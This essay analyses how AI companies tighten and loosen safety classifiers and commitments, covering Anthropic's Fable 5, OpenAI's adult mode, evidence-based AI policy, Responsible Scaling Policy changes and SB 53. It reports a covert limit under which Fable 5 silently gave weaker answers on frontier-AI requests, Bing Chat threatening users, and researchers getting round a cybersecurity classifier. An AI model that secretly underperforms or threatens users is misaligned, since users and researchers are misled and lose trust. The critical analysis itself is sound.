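Anthropic loosened the biology classifier on August 7, after rewriting the rules for what it should block, consulting experts inside and outside the company, and retraining it. In Anthropic's tests, the new version switched models about 85% less often on biology. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for how often the new version misses requests it should catch. The company said only that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests and on research that could be used for good or harm.

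A second loosening came with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cybersecurity filters in Claude Code intervened about 60% less often per session. This was partly because Anthropic began allowing people to use the model to find software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them. So the 60% drop doesn't measure how much more accurate the filters became. Two outside organisations tested the new safeguards before release, and Anthropic found no evidence of a bypass it rated critical.

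In June, before either of these changes, Anthropic had tightened the same model's cybersecurity filter. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. Anthropic's own tests found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, but it still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this classifier also flagged more harmless programming work. The classifier may have added little protection, but restoring access to the model was a large benefit.

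OpenAI also started with strict safeguards for Astra, after deciding they were good enough for release. It expected them to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and warned that they might interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity, particularly agents' long tasks. If the monitoring system pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. A task running through the API stops, so a false alarm can be much more disruptive there.

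Sometimes a developer can reduce both kinds of error. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. Checking who is asking can also help. Anthropic and OpenAI give vetted professionals fewer restrictions. In September, however, Anthropic's programme for Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, covered only American organisations.

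### Fable 5's hidden limits

Fable 5 was also designed to give a weaker answer, without telling the user, when it detected a request for help building frontier AI models, such as designing the infrastructure to train them. Anthropic disclosed this restriction in the model's 319-page system card, a document on its tests and safeguards, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The reaction was furious, and Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company.

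Anthropic had a practical reason for hiding the limits. A visible safeguard takes time to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower, with fewer errors. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company called the decision to hide them "the wrong tradeoff".

The main argument for tightening on weak evidence is that people can retry a refused request elsewhere. Hiding the limits undermined that argument, because a researcher who doesn't know that the model's answers are being limited has no reason to look for another tool. The researcher might then publish a misleading test of the model's abilities or abandon a good idea because the answer made it look unworkable.

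It would also have made mistakes take longer to detect. Critics found the policy within hours because Anthropic had disclosed it, but the company would have had trouble learning which requests it had restricted by mistake. Users can't report a restriction they don't notice, and vague complaints about worse answers are hard to interpret, as Anthropic had found with Claude Code.

The damage to trust could spread well beyond 0.03% of traffic, because anyone who got a poor technical answer might now wonder whether it was deliberate. Understanding AI reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". Anthropic could change the setting in a few days, but people would still know it had been willing to use it.

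On June 10, the day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the limits visible. The restrictions stayed, but the model would openly hand flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an analysis by Zvi Mowshowitz, calls the secrecy a serious mistake but accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction itself. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the visible version. The change is probably still worthwhile, since users can report those mistakes and work around them.

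### OpenAI's relaxed rules for ChatGPT

In October 2025, by contrast, OpenAI announced that it would relax ChatGPT's restrictions in most cases. Sam Altman wrote that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health, which had made it less useful to many people who had no such problems. He said OpenAI had now mitigated the serious problems and could relax the restrictions safely. Verified adults would also be able to generate erotica from December. After criticism, Altman replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*).

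The announcement contained no test results, but OpenAI published some about two weeks later. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its updated model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The test results are good evidence that the model had improved. But the tests measured its answers in conversations, so they couldn't show how months of using a less restricted model would affect someone.

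The erotica feature, known as adult mode, missed its December launch date and a second one in early 2026. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* reports that OpenAI wanted more time to get the experience right and had more urgent upgrades to make. In March 2026 the company shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes this to pressure from inside and outside the company, while TechSpot's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* reports OpenAI's explanation that it was focusing on other products.

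Advisers had warned of unhealthy emotional attachment and suicide, and failures in age checks could have exposed millions of minors to explicit content, according to a machine-written summary in OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026). An adult whom an age check mistakes for a minor can complain and prove their age, as Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' on Hold Indefinitely* describes, but a 15-year-old whom it mistakes for an adult has little reason to report the error.

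In September 2026, adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotica, according to the Brazilian article *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026). A month later, the non-profit Common Sense Media found that protections OpenAI had promised in ChatGPT for Teens weren't working as described, according to *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026). ChatGPT for Teens is a separate product, but the finding is a reason to doubt that OpenAI could reliably keep adult content from minors. OpenAI held back adult mode, the riskier change, but never specified what evidence would have been enough to launch it.

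### Whether the asymmetry is consistent

OpenAI and Anthropic have generally tightened their defaults for weapons and hacking on suspicion and loosened them after further testing. They have been less consistent elsewhere. Before publishing the evidence, OpenAI announced that it would relax its mental-health restrictions. Anthropic restricted help with AI research even though its *System Card* (2026) says it was "uncertain about the severity" of the risk.

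Commercial interests can favor either tighter or looser safety defaults. Anthropic's limits on AI research also hindered its competitors. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) notes that Anthropic's later loosening of them addressed customers' complaints shortly before a planned stock market listing. A company should therefore have to explain both whom a stricter setting protects and what a looser one might allow.

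### Reviews and expiry dates

A developer that tightens a filter on weak evidence should later check whether the filter was needed. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the ASL-3 protections if Claude Opus 4 did not need them, but gave no date for deciding. By June 2026 it was using the ASL-3 classifiers on all its recent frontier models. According to its system card, once suitable protections are in place, the company may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed the threshold. The classifiers were probably justified by then, because the newer models were more capable, but less detailed analysis could also keep an unnecessary filter in place for years.

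For safeguards against severe dangers, a scheduled review is better than an expiry date, with the strict setting staying on until the developer decides otherwise. An expiry date would also force a decision, as it does for Europe's one-year drug authorisations, but a missed deadline would leave the model less protected. When a drug authorisation lapses, the drug comes off the market. Automatic expiry makes more sense for something like a filter on swearing, where a lapse would do little harm.

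The review needs evidence about both errors, blocking harmless requests and allowing dangerous ones. A developer could run a looser filter in the background, without letting it affect any answers, and have people read the requests that only the strict filter blocks. A random sample of 400 would show what share were harmless to within about five percentage points. But even if all 400 were harmless, up to about 0.75% of such requests could still be dangerous, and attackers might send more of them once the filter changed. That evidence could be enough to justify allowing crude jokes, but not help with virology.

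## Adopting and abandoning safety rules

The proposal also covers policies. A legislature can repeal a law about AI, and a company can drop a promise about safety. Under the graded version, adopting a rule that would be hard to abandon requires stronger evidence than adopting one that people could easily drop.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, made a similar argument about legislation. They were writing during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

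1. Scientists still understand little about the risks of AI.
2. A major law based on a poor understanding of the risks may do more harm than good.
3. Holding off until the evidence improves does less harm than a mistaken law would.

They conclude that "highly committal policy" should meet a high evidentiary standard. They state the first two premises, but the conclusion also depends on the third, the assumption that leaving things alone is safe. They also don't define "highly committal". A law that is hard to repeal would presumably count, but so might an expensive one that the legislature could repeal within a year.

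Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in February 2025 with *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Their argument has four steps:

1. The evidence about AI is biased, because companies choose what to disclose, researchers study the harms that are easiest to measure, and a disaster that has never happened leaves no record.
2. A lack of evidence of danger is therefore only a weak sign of safety.
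3. Some rules would make companies produce the missing evidence.
4. Demanding strong evidence for every rule would block those rules too.

They conclude that a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt such rules. One of their examples is Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so other developers couldn't learn from the incident.

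Likelihood ratios show how much selective disclosure matters. Suppose dangerous models always fail a company's internal test, safe models always pass, and the company reveals one failure in five. Outsiders who know only that no failure has been reported should raise their odds that the model is safe by a factor of just 1.25. If the law made the company reveal every failure, they could conclude from the lack of a report that the model is safe.

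Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had industry ties it didn't disclose. That is a reason to check the article's argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it. In July 2025 the same 17 researchers and three others published a follow-up that disclosed such ties. By then the two sides' positions were much closer than the titles of their papers suggest. The researchers acknowledged that people have used calls for evidence to justify inaction, as the tobacco industry did, and they recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, encourage testing before release, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith.

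Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between adopting bad rules early and leaving people unprotected while evidence comes in. Anthropic (2026) describes an example in its announcement of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company's models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

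### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which makes them document and report what they are doing. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason not to postpone process rules. They list 15 goals for process rules, including registering frontier models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these, and Britain and the United States one each.

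Their distinction explains a disagreement about computing power. Many AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of it, and Bommasani and colleagues object that there is no solid evidence for these thresholds. A badly chosen threshold could do real damage in a law that banned models, but if the law only required developers to register them, a few companies would fill in forms unnecessarily. The proposal would suggest that the same weak evidence could be enough for registration but not for a ban.

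California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, saying that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains that the drafters followed a state blueprint that favoured gathering evidence over prescriptive controls. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but the law sets no standard for how well they must manage them. Catastrophic risks are those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat.

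Disclosure rules therefore satisfy much of what both sides want, although they aren't fully reversible. If a published description of a company's security turns out to help thieves, repealing the duty to publish won't undo the disclosure. Casper and colleagues would limit this problem by giving the authorities the full documents and the public a redacted version. A duty to publish can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down the dangers of their products, since opposing lawyers might find the documents. Companies have less room to avoid finding problems if the law requires them to run the tests as well as publish the results.

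The larger difficulty is that disclosure doesn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. A legislature that learns of a danger in March may still be debating it when the model comes out in June. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, describes tripwires as a way to shorten the delay. With a tripwire, governments and companies agree in advance on restrictions that take effect only if a model shows a specified dangerous capability. They can agree on these restrictions even if they disagree about whether a model will ever show that capability. But a tripwire depends on tests that can show clearly when a model has crossed it, and on governments and companies keeping to the agreement once it goes against their interests.

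### Promises that are useful because they are hard to break

A company that edits a system prompt wants to be able to change it back. With a promise, that freedom can defeat the purpose.

Suppose a company promises to pause training whenever its safeguards aren't ready, and its rival will pause too if it expects the company to keep its word. Pausing would cost the company 50 units of profit. If breaking the promise would cost it only 10 units through damage to its reputation, the company will break it, and a rival that foresees this won't pause either. If breaking the promise would cost it 60, the company will keep it and both will pause. A high reversal cost only made mistakes worse in the earlier calculations, but here the promise doesn't work without one.

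A binding promise can also commit a company to a mistake, such as a threshold so low that it halts work on harmless models. So it makes sense to require good evidence before making such a promise. Dropping a promise needs good evidence too. The company could quickly restore the old wording, but its rivals, staff and customers would know that it had abandoned the promise once and might do so again.

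### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment.

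Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, which weakened the public case for action. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". In the policy, Anthropic adds that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

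The third reason is good evidence that Anthropic could not have met its highest security standard. It is weaker evidence for dropping the promise to pause, because the company had said it would pause if it couldn't meet a standard. The case for dropping the promise therefore depends mainly on the claim that a pause by one company alone would make the world less safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

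An economist might have advised Anthropic to keep the promise until the situation arose, particularly since the old policy already allowed exceptions. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second let it lower its protections if a rival was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who analysed the change for GovAI, a research organisation, explain that relying on this clause could have been worse, because Anthropic would have had a reason to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Anthropic also argued that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because the admission could trigger a pause.

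Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, especially the loss of the pause commitment, which they think makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They later viewed the change more positively because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and thought it better to be honest about that than to retain a commitment it wouldn't honor. They also valued the regular risk reports that version 3.0 introduced, though they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

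Critics said Anthropic had made the commitment look more binding than it was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had said so, but he admits it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Given the escape clause, the charge that Anthropic misled people is stronger than the charge that it broke its word. Later promises may lose about as much credibility either way, since readers will now check them for similar clauses.

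Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks fit, and in November 2026 the company postponed training its next model. In Version 3.4, Anthropic also makes a narrower promise. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. But rivals can't count on a voluntary pause as they could on a binding one, and few would know whether Anthropic thought it was far enough ahead for the promise to apply.

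A law could bind every American developer at once. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* that Anthropic asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help improve future ones. Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that if Anthropic believed its own reasoning about competition, it should push harder for regulation.

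### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to weaken its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks have changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

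This clause requires better evidence than Anthropic's old one because it applies only after a rival releases a model, not when a rival is forecast to pass a threshold soon. The public acknowledgement also makes it harder to abandon a requirement quietly. But it is easy to be more protective than a rival with no safeguards. If several companies adopt such clauses, one reckless release could let them all relax their requirements, and none would have to tighten them again if the reckless company withdrew its model.

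### Making a rule easier or harder to change

Lawmakers and companies can partly choose how reversible a rule will be. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This makes a mistaken law easier to remove, so less evidence is needed to pass it. But a good law can also lapse for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as a deadlocked legislature. Sunset clauses also work badly for promises such as an agreement to pause, because a developer has less reason to hold back when everyone knows the agreement is about to end.

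A scheduled review leaves the rule in force while someone reconsiders it. SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year, and lets a state department advise the legislature on which companies the law should cover. As with safety filters, a scheduled review is probably the better choice for a rule against severe harm.

SB 53 also makes frameworks harder to abandon quietly. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, explains that developers must follow the framework they publish if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore legally lower its standards, but it can't ignore them while they remain its published policy. The law doesn't require advance notice, so staff and customers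 may learn of a change after it has taken effect. A month's advance notice would give critics a chance to object while the company could still back down easily. Urgent changes that strengthen protections could be exempt, as they are under the rules for drug labels.

Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to protect the company's public mission. Board approval slows down a hasty executive but offers less protection when the whole company would profit from a weaker rule.

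### Who decides that a change is minor

SB 53 requires a justification only for material changes, and the developer initially decides which changes are material. A developer that wants to avoid attention therefore has a reason to call a change minor.

In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) called a May 2025 edit to a footnote a "minor revision". The footnote listed attackers that the company's ASL-3 security standard didn't have to stop. It had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic began using ASL-3 protections the same month. The edit may have been a reasonable admission of what the company could defend against, and it was easy to reverse. But if an insider had stolen the model's weights in the meantime, restoring the footnote would not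 have undone the theft. An outsider who classified changes by the harm that could remain after reversal might not have called this one minor.

One remedy is to agree in advance which kinds of edit count as material, as drug regulators do for manufacturing changes. Any edit that removes a type of attacker from the rules, raises a danger threshold or lengthens the time between tests could count automatically. The developer would then have to persuade someone else that a particular edit was harmless.

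Another is to let any one of several people raise the alarm. Anthropic already does this for its risk reports. If the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust judges that the public version omits important information, the report counts as significantly redacted. Anthropic must then get an outside review if the report covers a highly capable model. The same arrangement could work for policy changes, with at least one of those people outside the company. A false alarm would usually delay a change by a few weeks, while a missed problem could lead to a change that nobody can undo.

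The outside reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust approves them. They may publish their criticisms as long as they don't reveal confidential information. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a review of whether it has followed its main procedures, but this wouldn't catch a bad change that the board had approved according to those procedures.

Outside assessors began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire,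 each with an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

People with this access could judge whether a change is hard to undo much better than someone who sees only the published policy. But unlike bank examiners, these assessors don't work for a regulator that can order a company to stop. Timing also matters more for them than for most critics. If their report on a prompt edit is late, the company can still reverse the edit, but a late report on a release of weights is useful only for explaining what went wrong. If a company wants their judgement on an irreversible change, it has to ask early and hold the change until they answer.
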